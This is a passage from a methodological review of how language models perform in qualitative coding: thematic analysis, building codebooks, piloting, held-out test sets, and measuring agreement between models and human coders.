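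Some of the failures therefore come from the instructions. Another example is an early test of Microsoft Copilot that Tanisha Jowsey and colleagues ran in September 2024. De Paoli (2025) writes in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?* that the team gave Copilot entire sets of interviews and asked for every phase of thematic analysis in one prompt. One set contained interviews with 21 practitioners and 12 parents who had traits of borderline personality disorder. Copilot produced eight themes, all about parents. It invented seven of its eight quotations and altered the other.

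De Paoli reanalysed these interviews with GPT-4o, one at a time, with separate steps for coding, merging duplicates and forming themes. This produced themes for both parents and practitioners, and 20 of the extracted quotations also appear in the original paper. De Paoli found counterparts for nine of the eleven original themes in the separate analyses of the two groups, though some matches are loose, such as "managing emotions" with "Need for Tailored Interventions". The original theme about the impact of trauma had no counterpart until De Paoli analysed both groups together. GPT-4o and the 2024 version of Copilot are now old, but the improvement from working in steps shows that a single prompt can be a poor test of a model.

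Models also write codes at uneven levels of detail. *LOGOS* (2025) measured how reusable a model's codes were across texts and how well they fitted each text. Plain open coding scored 0.21 for reuse and 0.64 for fit. LLooM, a 2024 tool that groups open codes under broader concepts, scored 0.92 for reuse and 0.48 for fit. The method that *LOGOS* proposes almost matched LLooM on reuse, at 0.89, and fitted the texts better, at 0.54. Codes specific enough to describe each text well leave a researcher with thousands of labels, as in the study of Claude's values, and using broader codes makes counting easier but loses detail.

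Rare themes can disappear because of how the task is set up. Bergmann and colleagues prompted GPT-5.4 to look for "recurring themes, topics, or intents" and then sort the answers into what it had found. A concern that only one student raised could easily end up without a category. The loss would barely change the adjusted Rand index, since one misplaced answer among 266 affects fewer than 1% of the pairs.

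When a model builds its themes step by step, the order of the text can affect them. Jeldtoft and Yousef had the model create its first themes from 12 randomly chosen codes and then try to fit the remaining codes into them. The model revised the themes only after 20 codes had failed to fit. They suspect that this favoured the early themes, but they did not test it. Repeating the procedure with the codes in a different order would show how much the result depends on the starting batch.

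Running a model several times on the same text with the same prompt shows whether its results are stable. *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025) ran three models six times each on one interview with a therapist, compared all 15 pairs of runs for each model, and kept the themes that appeared in at least half the runs. This cutoff filters out themes that arise by chance, but it can remove rare insights, and the themes it keeps can still be wrong.

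Dependence on the prompt and the loss of rare themes are likely to persist in 2026 models, because both come partly from the procedure. With GPT-5.4, agreement on themes is also still lower than agreement on codes, and both vary widely between questions. It is less clear whether surface reading persists. The best evidence for it comes from GPT-4o and the small models that Parfenova and colleagues tested, and current models may be much better at following a conversation. The broad themes in the Danish study came from a small 2024 model, so they don't show that the leading models have the same problem.

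### The objection that agreement is the wrong test

Some qualitative researchers reject these comparisons altogether. Many of them use reflexive thematic analysis, a method developed by the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke. Researchers using it interpret the material from their own position and examine how their background shapes what they see. In December 2025, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues published an open letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research*, on behalf of 419 researchers from 32 countries. They argue that such an analysis requires "a subjective, positioned, and reflexive researcher", and that a language model is not one.

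Glessmer (2026), who welcomed the letter, lists its three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research should be done by humans, and the technology does too much harm to the environment and to the workers who filter toxic content for it. In a later post, Glessmer (2026) quotes proponents of the reflexive method who reject "the notion that coding can ever be accurate". They think that meaning isn't fixed in the text, and that it therefore makes no sense to combine the method with codebooks or consensus coding.

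Suppose one researcher, who once left a secure job, finds the assistant's advice to the payroll clerk timid, and another, who grew up in a family with debts, finds it caring. In a reflexive analysis, both would explain how their history affects their reading and then develop that reading further. Low agreement would not be a fault, and forcing them to agree would lose part of the analysis. A model can write either interpretation on request, but it has no personal experience of work or family debt to examine.

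Several replies accept part of this argument but reject a general ban. Greenhalgh (2026), in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the concerns about meaning, bias and the environment, but wants to distinguish AI-led from human-led analysis. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejecting generative AI completely could isolate qualitative research and prevent its methods from developing. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer (2026), in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI includes many different models, some of which researchers can configure themselves. They argue that these models suit qualitative work because they take context into account.

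De Paoli proposes asking whether a model's results are close enough to a human analyst's, rather than whether a machine can understand, a practical test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. On this view, researchers should study the model and the researcher together, including the researcher's choices about prompts and steps. This answers the claim that models cannot produce a usable analysis, but not the reflexive researchers' main point, because they deny that similarity to another analyst's results makes an analysis good.

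If they are right that there is no accurate coding, the differences between Copilot's themes and the original researchers' don't show that Copilot was wrong. The quotations Copilot invented in the test are still errors, since anyone can check whether a participant said the words.

The objection to using agreement as a test is weaker for studies that count how often codes occur, because their results shouldn't depend on who did the coding. Researchers who reject the test can still use open codes to develop an interpretation, but they have no good basis for publishing percentages based on those codes.

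Some teams now read the data themselves and give the model a narrower task. In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), two researchers coded interviews and refined their codes through discussion, without calculating agreement. One of them then used Claude Opus 5.5 to find overlapping codes and reduce the list to 141. That researcher reviewed 72 of the decisions and changed eight. The whole team developed the themes. With this approach, people still work directly with the interviews, although merging codes also involves interpretation.

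## Turning open codes into a codebook

Researchers cannot reliably count open codes such as "prudence" and "financial caution" until they decide which ones mean the same thing. To turn the codes into a codebook, they merge synonyms, choose how fine the distinctions should be, define each remaining code, pilot the definitions on real text and revise them. They then freeze the codebook before coding the full dataset.

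Whether to merge two codes depends on what the study is for. In the payroll clerk's conversation, the advice to check her savings protects her income, while the advice to try the workshop first lets her change her mind. One code is enough for a study of how often assistants urge caution, but a study of what kind of caution they urge needs two. Researchers can combine fine codes later, but they have to code the texts again to split a broad one. However, each fine code appears less often and is harder to tell from the others, which is a reason not to keep every distinction.

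Two Anthropic projects shortened the same list of 3,307 values, one mostly with software and the other by hand.

### Grouping the labels with software

Huang and colleagues arranged the labels in a hierarchy. Their software turned each label into an embedding and grouped the embeddings with k-means, a standard method that places a chosen number of centres among the points, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps. For each group, the software then proposed broader categories, also taking into account nearby labels from outside the group.

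Claude 3.5 Haiku then removed duplicate categories and refined the rest. It assigned each label to the best-fitting category, using random sampling so that the order of the labels wouldn't affect the result, and rewrote each category's name and description to fit the labels assigned to it. It repeated these steps on the new categories until it reached the top level. The team reviewed every category by hand and rewrote names and descriptions that were unclear, wordy or inaccurate.

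The team chose the number of levels, L, and the number of categories at the top. A formula then set the planned size of each level, n_l, relative to the level below it:

n_l / n_(l−1) = (n_top / n_base)^(1/(L−1))

With 3,307 labels at the base, 5 categories at the top and 4 levels in total, the ratio of each level's size to the one below should be (5/3,307)^(1/3), or about 0.115. This gives 380, 44 and 5 categories above the base. Huang and colleagues report 266, 26 and 5. Removing duplicates may explain the gap, since it leaves fewer categories than planned.

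There are five top categories because the team asked for five, so the number isn't evidence that Claude's values come in five kinds. The boundaries between the categories are also partly accidental. In its guidance on a similar method for grouping summaries of conversations, Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different groups, and that there is often no single best way to divide the data. It also warns that Claude can exaggerate when naming groups, for example by calling agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy". Editing the names by hand helps with the exaggeration but doesn't make the boundaries more stable.

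Other teams have models group the codes, as a form of axial coding. *From Quotes to Concepts* (Parfenova, Graus and Pfeffer, 2026) adds this step, which Parfenova's earlier experiments left out. Several models write open codes for transcripts of political debates while another model moderates, and a further step groups the codes into broader categories.

### Merging the labels by hand

For Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (July 2026), researchers sorted the 3,307 labels by hand and merged those with similar meanings into 339 values. They wanted to compare Claude models and languages, and thought that comparing thousands of values one by one would be unwieldy and obscure broader trends.

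A person merging labels by hand can notice when two similarly worded labels mean different things, which an embedding may miss. But the shorter list still has separate entries for similar values, such as "responsibility", "responsible communication" and "responsible guidance", or "warmth", "positivity" and "positive framing". Anyone marking each one as present or absent needs rules for telling them apart. The result of hand merging also depends on who does it. A second person could sort a few hundred of the labels independently, and the adjusted Rand index would measure how far the two groupings agree.

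Both the software and the people sorted short labels without the conversations they came from, so neither could distinguish the different meanings of a label like "authenticity".

### A list from data or a list from theory

A researcher could skip this work and use Schwartz's ten values instead. The shares below, which Huang and colleagues calculated from all occurrences of value labels, give an idea of how an assistant's values would fit into those ten categories. The nearest matches are based on Schwartz's definitions, and some are loose.

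| Category built from the data | Share of occurrences | What it covers | Nearest values in Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Quality, efficiency, getting things done | Achievement, loosely |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Sound reasoning and knowledge | Self-direction, loosely |
| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, respect, community | Benevolence, universalism, conformity, tradition |
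| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment | Security, universalism |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy, self-expression | Self-direction, stimulation |

The practical and epistemic categories make up more than half of the total, and Schwartz's list fits them worst. It has no obvious place for "clarity" or "thoroughness". A coder would probably file "helpfulness" under benevolence, and the study would then count routine tasks, such as shortening product titles, as evidence that the assistant is very caring. Schwartz's achievement category covers a person's own success, which an assistant isn't pursuing when it tidies a spreadsheet.

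A list built from data can also miss values, because it contains only what the first coder noticed in the first set of conversations. The 339 values come from labels for conversations in February 2025, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Anthropic used them to study Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. If the newer models expressed a value missing from the list, the codebook would have no code for it. A theoretical list also helps coders notice which values are absent. If an assistant almost never favours pleasure for its own sake, a coder using Schwartz's list will record that hedonism is rare, while a list built from the assistant's replies may not include hedonism at all. Results coded with Schwartz's values are also easier to compare with surveys of people.

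Researchers can build the list from data and then check it against theory. Huang and colleagues did this and found an equivalent in their hierarchy for every value in Schwartz's and Rokeach's lists. Some of their matches are debatable. For example, they pair Schwartz's stimulation with values including "Intellectual curiosity and exploration", although curiosity fits self-direction at least as well.

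### Writing the definitions

A definition should let someone who missed all the team's discussions code the text as the team would. An entry for one of the codes from the payroll clerk's conversation might look like this:

| Part of the entry | "Keeping a way back" |
|---|---|
| Definition | The assistant favours steps that the user can undo |
| Apply when | It advises a trial, a delay or a smaller first step before a lasting one |
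| Do not apply when | It only warns of risk, or only advises saving money (use "financial security") |
| Example | "ask for part-time hours and try the workshop two days a week" |
| Near miss | "work out how many months your savings would cover" |

Part-time hours would also protect some of the clerk's income, so the codebook needs a rule on whether one sentence can receive both codes.

In practice, codebooks often rely on exclusions to separate categories. Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) gives the definitions for a study of emotional conversations. "Coaching" covers personal growth but excludes business, marketing and sports coaching. "Psychotherapy or counseling" excludes conversations about the profession, such as help with a business plan for a counselling company. The prompt has an "other" option and lists the categories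 in random order, so a model that tends to pick the first option won't always favour the same category.

Codes with several levels need a definition for each level. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs or take over their moral judgements and decisions. They rated three such risks, and four conditions that might make them worse, as none, mild, moderate or severe. For moral judgements, the rating is mild if the user occasionally asks for the assistant's opinion on values, moderate if the assistant becomes the judge of right and wrong ("tell me if I'm a good person"), and severe if the user systematically hands moral judgement over ("I only trust your ethical guidance"). The sample phrases help because coders could easily disagree about what counts as "systematically".

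### What a pilot reveals

In a pilot, people and the model code the same small set of texts, and the team examines every disagreement. People should code first, since Schroeder and colleagues showed that a model's suggestions strongly shift human labels.

Anthropic ran two pilots on public WildChat conversations for its study of emotional conversations. The first turned up many requests to write fiction, sample assessment reports and advertisements for coaching businesses. These requests used the vocabulary of emotional support, but the users weren't seeking support, so the team added a filter to remove them. The team also merged psychotherapy and counselling, which had started as separate categories, after finding that they overlapped. Human coders struggled to agree on a single topic per conversation, because someone with trouble at work might want advice about a colleague, coaching for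 a promotion and help with burnout. The team therefore allowed several topics per conversation.

The team also checked for missing categories. Claude judged separately whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant, and 86% of those it called significant also fell into at least one of the six categories. Much of the rest involved medical questions, dream interpretation and poetry analysis, which the team had left out on purpose. A study of values could similarly ask a model to write down any value missing from the codebook.

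The first draft of a codebook can be poor. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 Claude conversations to learn what people delegate to AI, how much control they keep and where the work goes wrong. The team members independently listed possible themes, drawing on earlier research, then grouped them through discussion and ended up with 17 questions to ask about each conversation. For each question, they coded ten WildChat conversations by hand and compared their answers with those of Claude Haiku 4.5, which agreed with them 56% of the time. They used the disagreements to sharpen the definitions and focus the prompts on what each question was meant to measure, and continued until the model matched them on all the sampled conversations.

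Next, they ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. They measured this with normalised entropy, H / log K, where H is the Shannon entropy of the answers and K is the number of categories. It is 1 if all categories are equally common and 0 if every answer is the same. If one of four categories received 85% of the answers and the others 5% each, the question would score 0.42. Most of their questions scored well, including 0.75 for how critical the task was and 0.80 for how users engaged with the output. They added a sixth point to three rating scales to discourage the model from choosing the middle value, 3, by default.

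A question with high entropy separates conversations, but not necessarily correctly, since a model answering at random would score close to 1. Low entropy isn't always a fault, because most values are rare. An accurate yes-or-no code for "filial piety", for example, would have an entropy near zero.

A pilot of ten random conversations will probably contain no examples of a rare code. *LLM-based Filtering to Develop Reliable Coding Schemes* addresses this problem for rare debugging strategies. A model searches for likely cases, people discuss them and refine the definition, and the team then measures agreement on a sample in which likely cases are overrepresented.

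Piloting a question doesn't always reveal its faults. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups, including Shao's at Stanford, test their questions on WildChat before running them on Claude conversations. Anthropic still removed one question from the Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that the prompt's wording had produced misleading descriptions.

### The model as a literal reader

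When a model and a person disagree in a pilot, the model isn't always the cause. *Qualitative coding schemes meet language models* (Fusaroli, 2026) describes a workshop at Aarhus University in November 2026 where 17 participants used models to code conversational repair in transcripts of autistic and non-autistic children talking with their caregivers. Repair is what people do when they fail to hear or understand each other, as when one asks "In the what?" and the other repeats the phrase.

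Fusaroli calls a model that applies a codebook literally "a good sparring partner". Its disagreements with the experts can expose an unwritten rule, a gap in the codebook, or a case that can't be decided from the text. Suppose a child mentions seeing a fox at school and the caregiver replies "You saw a what?" If the codebook says to mark any request to repeat something, a literal model will mark this reply. An experienced coder may leave it out as an expression of surprise, under a rule that isn't in the codebook. And if the transcript doesn't record tone of voice, perhaps nobody can tell whether the caregiver was surprised or hadn't heard.

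The same questions come up when coding values. In the three-code codebook for the payroll clerk, "personal fulfilment" applies when the assistant treats interest or boredom as a reason to stay or go. The assistant suggested trying the workshop but never said why. A person may well read concern for the clerk's boredom into that suggestion, but a model that applies the definition literally will not. The team has to decide whether an unstated reason counts and record its decision.

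Repair is also hard for models to code. *Human vs LLM in Conversational Repair Annotation* (2026) reports only weak agreement between models and people on two collections of dialogue, even with prompts that guided the models through the reasoning step by step. Unwritten rules may explain part of the disagreement, but the models may also have misread the conversations. Reading the disagreements one by one is the only way to find out, which is why Fusaroli argues for designing the model's role carefully instead of setting a kappa it must reach.

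### Tuning until the model agrees

Revising a codebook after disagreements is the purpose of a pilot, but it makes the pilot texts useless for measuring accuracy. A prompt that codes 80% of conversations correctly has an 11% chance of getting ten out of ten right. If a team tries 20 such prompts and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 90%. Real revisions are not independent, but they target the conversations that the model got wrong, which makes a perfect score even easier to reach.

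The 100% that Shao and colleagues reached therefore shows that they resolved the disagreements they had found, not how often the model was right in the other 249,834 conversations. Even on fresh texts, ten correct answers out of ten would be compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

The remedy is a held-out test set, a sample of texts that nobody consults while revising the codebook. People code it blind, the model codes it once with the final prompt, and the team reports the result whatever it is. If the result is bad and the team revises again, it needs a new test set. *When Youth Enter The Chat*, a paper on measuring how students talk in class, describes held-out sets as common practice.

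Anthropic came close to this in its study of emotional conversations. After the pilots, three people practised on 11 conversations, resolved their disagreements and then coded 100 conversations independently. The conversations came from users who had agreed to share them, not from WildChat. The model agreed with the coders 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation, 89.8% on whether Claude pushed back and 93.9% on whether the user wanted a piece of content. These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement.

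Sharma and colleagues also used a held-out set of 50 conversations, with seven ratings for each. They included extra conversations that an early version of the classifier had rated severe, because a random sample would have contained almost none. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating as the human coder 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is a lenient test, since a model that always answered "mild" would pass it on every rating except "severe". Only one person coded the set, so the 74% can't be compared with how often two human coders would agree.

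For rarer events, such as a user regretting a message that the assistant had written, the researchers had too few cases for a test set, so they revised the prompts until the model agreed with them on a handful of examples. They argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many while they were searching for these examples. That is reasonable, but it leaves the number of missed cases unknown. They found no example of a user who had clearly adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values, and the classifier later found none in the main data. Such cases may be very rare, or the classifier may be unable to recognise them.

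A held-out set can't reveal every effect of tuning a codebook. Suppose a team keeps narrowing its definition of "empathy" until the model agrees with the human coders, and the final definition is "the assistant says it is sorry to hear something". People and the model will agree almost perfectly on new conversations, but the code now measures a stock phrase. To catch this, someone who has seen only the original research question can code part of the test set. If that person finds empathy in many replies that the codebook excludes, the definition has become too narrow.

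Freezing the codebook also means recording which version produced the results. Shao and colleagues say they extended three rating scales from five points to six, but in their results section they describe the same scales as 1 to 5. Without knowing where the scale ends, a reader can't be sure what an average of 2.74 for the precision of users' requests means. Publishing the exact prompt, the model's name and the date of the last change would settle such questions.

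## How reliably models apply a codebook

Once a team has frozen its codebook, a model can apply it to every text in the study. The model's agreement with human coders depends on the prompt, the model and the codes. In recent studies, agreement ranges from almost zero to nearly the human benchmark, sometimes within one codebook.

Early results were modest, and the models tested are now outdated. *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues (2023) found fair to substantial agreement between people and GPT-3, and that Dunivin later found GPT-4 much more reliable than GPT-3.5 on historical news passages. *Comparing the Efficacy and Efficiency of Human and Generative AI* found only 37% agreement with human coders for ChatGPT and 36% for Google's Bard.

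### What to put in the prompt

A researcher has to decide how fully to define the codes, whether to add examples, how much text to show the model at once, and whether to ask for reasoning or repeated answers. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several of these choices together in *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, scored 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes, such as whether the teacher keeps track of the whole that a fraction refers to. The scores were 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial evidence and 2 for explicit evidence. Two experts agreed on the reference scores through discussion.

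The team compared its initial prompt with a version it had refined on other interviews by clarifying the boundaries between scores and adjusting the examples. With each prompt, it also tried asking the model to reason in four steps before scoring, and taking the most common score from ten runs. The table shows kappa between the model's scores and the experts' scores.

| Procedure | Initial prompt | Refined prompt |
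|---|---|---|
| One run, no reasoning steps | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| One run with reasoning steps | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ten runs, no reasoning steps | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Ten runs with reasoning steps | 0.38 | 0.61 |

The refined prompt did better in every row, and reasoning helped only when the prompt was already good. Reasoning can't supply a rule that the prompt leaves out, and it may give the model more room to justify its own reading. The differences are small in absolute terms. The rise from 0.49 to 0.60 amounts to about ten of the 240 scores, and Tang and colleagues ran no significance tests. The refined prompt reached a kappa of 0.74 on the five interviews used to develop it, so results on those interviews greatly overstated its reliability.

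A model given only the name "financial security" must decide whether any mention of money counts, which a full definition can specify. No experiment here isolates the effect of giving full definitions rather than names alone. Li and colleagues suspect that models rely on the name even when they have the definition. Replacing the names with neutral labels, such as "code 7", would test this.

Longer definitions may reduce accuracy. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, used GPT-4o-mini on four datasets and found lower accuracy where the codebook was longer. But difficult codes need longer definitions, so difficulty rather than length may explain the lower accuracy. Kim and Mitchell tried to account for difficulty by measuring specialised vocabulary and ambiguous words, but these capture only part of what makes a code difficult.

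There is little evidence on how examples in the prompt affect performance. Tang and colleagues tested five prompts with three to seven examples. The prompt with four examples got two more of the 20 practice scores wrong than the others, which all performed identically.

Asking about one code at a time ensures that the model considers every code, but prevents it from comparing that code with the others. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Thematic Coding in Medical Education Research*, DeRegnaucourt, Jennings and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o about each of 49 codes separately for each of 48 excerpts from a focus group. The model wrongly applied a code 57 times and missed one 28 times. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 12 separate yes-or-no questions about each of 500 remarks. About 40% of the answers were yes, although a remark usually had only one of the 12 codes. Agreement was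 lower than when the models saw all the codes together, but the separate questions may not be the only cause, because the remarks were also different and contained mostly rare codes.

The right amount of context depends on the code. In the focus group, a medical student said a simulated patient encounter had ended while she was explaining her diagnosis. People coded her next remark, which continued the story, as "prematurely ended encounter". GPT-4o did not, because it judged each excerpt separately. But Kim and Mitchell found lower accuracy on longer excerpts, and the interviews that GPT-4.1 scored correctly on all four themes were shorter on average than the others. A prompt can include the earlier remarks as background and mark the one passage to code.

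### The humanitarian benchmark

Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, a benchmark of 46 configurations of 20 models. The texts were 150 invented answers, written as if by refugees, to a question about which of their needs a camp's assistance had not met. The model had to choose the main need from nine categories, including food, physical safety, "inclusivity" (discrimination or exclusion), "other" and "unrelated response". Each configuration coded every text seven times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

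Turning on reasoning raised alpha from 0.651 to 0.838 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.733 to 0.868 for Google's Gemma 4 31B, but only from 0.815 to 0.853 for the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. Marston and colleagues describe a consistent gain of 10 to 15 percentage points on a score that gives partial credit for naming a secondary need, but Opus 4.6 gained only 2.1 points on it.

Alpha reached 0.80, Krippendorff's usual standard, in 32 of the 46 configurations. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.922, while two experienced coders working independently had reached 0.938. The human figure measures the coders' agreement with each other, while Gemini's measures its agreement with a final reference based on both coders' work. A lead researcher settled the eight texts on which the coders disagreed. If the researcher sided with one of them each time, the average coder matched the reference on about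 97% of texts, slightly more often than Gemini, which matched it on 92.6%.

The task was also easier than coding most real interviews. The researchers had specified the main need before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each text, and the human coders agreed far more often than coders of values usually do. Marston and colleagues work with KoboToolbox, which has an interest in the outcome because it offers AI-assisted coding. However, they report results for all 46 configurations, including an alpha of 0.169 for Mistral Large 3.

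Some models with a high overall alpha did badly on particular codes. The codebook says to choose "inclusivity" when discrimination keeps someone from getting medical care, but some models chose "medical treatment". Of the 14 models the team studied closely, six chose "inclusivity" for fewer than 80% of the 19 texts where it was the main need. A model could miss five of these texts and lose only about three percentage points on the whole benchmark. None of the 14 got more than 91% of the "other" texts right, because models tended to pick the nearest listed need instead. In several cases, weaker models chose "education" for an answer that mentioned children but had nothing to do with learning.

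Agreement can be good even with a longer codebook. In Popchanovska and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini applied 32 codes for responses to AI failures about as consistently as people did. The team also wrote rules for separating similar codes, such as counting a regulator's fine as enforcement but voluntary compensation as a financial remedy. They left these rules out of the classification prompt, so including them might raise agreement further.

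### Rare and overlapping codes

Li and colleagues had much weaker results with a codebook of only 12 codes, applied to Chinese conversations in which medical students questioned a simulated patient. Human coders had applied the codebook with kappas of 0.95 to 1.00. The team gave several language models the codebook without worked examples and compared them with versions of BERT, a much smaller and older model, that it had trained on human-coded remarks.

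| Code | Share of remarks | BERT, kappa | GPT-4o, kappa | DeepSeek-V3.1, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine background question | 54.2% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Specifying symptoms | 21.8% | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Chitchat or reassurance | 8.1% | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Reasoning about a disease process | Under 3% | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Checking information | Under 3% | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
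| Repeating an earlier question | Under 3% | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Some of these codes are very close in meaning. "What triggered your chest pain today?" is coded as specifying a symptom, while "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" is coded as reasoning about a disease process. The wording barely distinguishes them, so a coder has to recognise that the second student is testing an explanation. In the yes-or-no version of the task, the models often assigned broader codes to such reasoning questions. Coders also need the earlier conversation to recognise a repeated question.

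The table shows that a small trained model can be the better choice for common codes if a team already has many coded texts. It doesn't show what current models can do with a refined prompt, because BERT had the advantage of training on coded examples and GPT-4o is a 2024 model. BERT was unreliable on the rarest codes, with a kappa of only 0.18 to 0.36 for three of them even after the team gave rare codes more weight in training.

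The team also tried splitting the coding between a model and an expert. A version of BERT coded 500 new remarks, and an expert reviewed the 44 whose codes were rare or low-confidence. The review took about 45 minutes and raised kappa from 0.62 to 0.66. When GPT-4o made the final decisions instead of the expert, kappa stayed at 0.62. This method misses rare cases that BERT gives a common code with high confidence, because the expert never sees them.

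### Judging people and models blind

All these comparisons treat people's codes as the standard. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption on 2,560 messages that school teachers and other educators exchanged with an AI assistant. Three trained people and five models applied a codebook of 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning". A message could have any number of codes and received about two on average.

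The average Jaccard index was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. Some of this gap may come from the human coders' shared habits rather than better coding by the people, because they had practised together for three rounds and kept a record of borderline decisions, while the models had only the prompt and the coders' written definitions.

To judge quality separately, the team recruited an education researcher with teaching experience who had not taken part in the coding. This verifier compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. Both sets in a pair were for the same message, and the verifier could prefer either set, accept both or reject both. In 555 of the pairs, one set came from a person and the other from a model. The verifier preferred one set in 515 of these, choosing the person's codes 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250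 times (48.5%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance.

| Model | Jaccard index with people | Comparisons won against people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.322 | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.340 | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.330 | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.234 | 39.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.276 | 37.3% |

The even split depends on which models took part. Without the two weaker models, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, the models would have won about 55% of the comparisons. Agreement with people separated these two from the three stronger models, but it did not show that the verifier judged the stronger models' codes to be about as good as people's.

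Liu and colleagues also ranked all eight coders with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each coder i a strength sᵢ such that

P(i preferred to j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

Claude Opus 4.8 had a strength of 0.351 and the best human coder had 0.288, so the verifier would be expected to prefer Claude's codes 51.6% of the time. GPT-4o had a strength of −0.524 and would be expected to win about 31% of comparisons with the same human coder.

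The results for individual codes varied much more. When only one set in a pair contained a given code, the team counted how often the verifier preferred that set.

| Code | Preferred when a person had applied it | Preferred when a model had applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Special Education (IEP) | 64% | 64% |
| Entire Lesson Planning | 32% | 56% |
| Inquiry and Deep Questions | 23% | 65% |
| Generate Summative Assessments | 75% | 21% |
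| Tiered Scaffolding | 86% | 27% |

The models did badly on codes that depend on a teacher's unstated purpose, such as whether a test is meant to give a final grade. The code "Entire Lesson Planning" poses more of a problem for the usual method. The human coders agreed fairly well on it, with a Jaccard index of 0.50, yet the verifier more often agreed with the models. Liu and colleagues conclude that the coders shared an overly narrow reading of the code. That would explain why the verifier tended to accept the models' extra uses of it, but not why the verifier rejected most of the uses that only the human coders had marked.

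This may be partly because the verifier chose between whole sets of codes, so a correct code could lose because of a bad code beside it or because the set lacked something important. The verifier may also have favoured sets with more codes. The three stronger models assigned 1.64 to 2.10 codes per message, compared with 1.52 for people, while GPT-4o left 41% of messages without any code. The figures for single codes are rough, since half the codes had 18 or fewer such comparisons.

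Treating human consensus as the truth can penalise good coding. Suppose three people overlook a request for discussion questions, and a model finds it. Scoring against their consensus counts this as a false positive, so a more observant model could get a lower F1. Consensus is good evidence for a code, especially when people reached it independently, but it doesn't prove the code is right.

One verifier can't settle that either, because another expert might have sided with the human coders, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Several blind verifiers, whose agreement with one another was published, would give a firmer answer. Until then, the study's grouping of codes (six that models can largely handle, 15 that need people, and others in between) is a hypothesis to test on new messages.

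### Model coders that vote or discuss

Voting works well when coders make independent errors. If three runs are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But a model tends to repeat its mistakes. The configurations that Marston and colleagues classed as reliable gave each text the same code in all seven runs. When Liu and colleagues ran four models twice, kappa between the runs was 0.87 to 0.995, far above the models' agreement with people. This is why ten runs added so little in the experiment with GPT-4.1. Repeated runs are more useful for finding unstable answers that a person should check.

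Different models tend to make different mistakes. In the study of educators' messages, people had also assigned 12% of the codes that only one of the five models found, 31% of those that three found and 63% of those that all five found. Requiring all five models to agree would therefore produce codes that match people's more often, but it would miss at least 32% of the codes that people had assigned, because no model found them.

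A model's stated confidence can also help sort its labels by reliability, but models use the confidence scale differently. Human coders had also assigned 83% of the codes that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a confidence of at least 0.9, and 17% of those in its lowest confidence range. GPT-4o never reported a confidence above 0.9, so a team that sent every label at 0.9 or below to human reviewers would have to check all of GPT-4o's labels.

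Some systems have model coders discuss their disagreements, as human coders do. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) compared this with a single model coder on 579 passages from online mathematics tutoring, using eight codes and six open models that are small by current standards (3 to 32 billion parameters). Two copies of a model coded each passage separately and then criticised each other's codes. If they still disagreed, a third copy decided. The researchers varied the copies' assigned personalities, such as "bold" or "empathetic", and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

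Across 77,273 decisions, the single coder agreed with people at least as often as the group did for five of the six models. For the sixth, DeepSeek-R1, the group agreed slightly more often (90.0% versus 89.9%). For the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, discussion lowered agreement from 85.5% to 81.6%. Of 432 comparisons of particular models, codes and settings, 70 showed statistically significant differences, and 65 of those favoured the single coder. The five that favoured discussion all involved one code and one model, OpenHermes.

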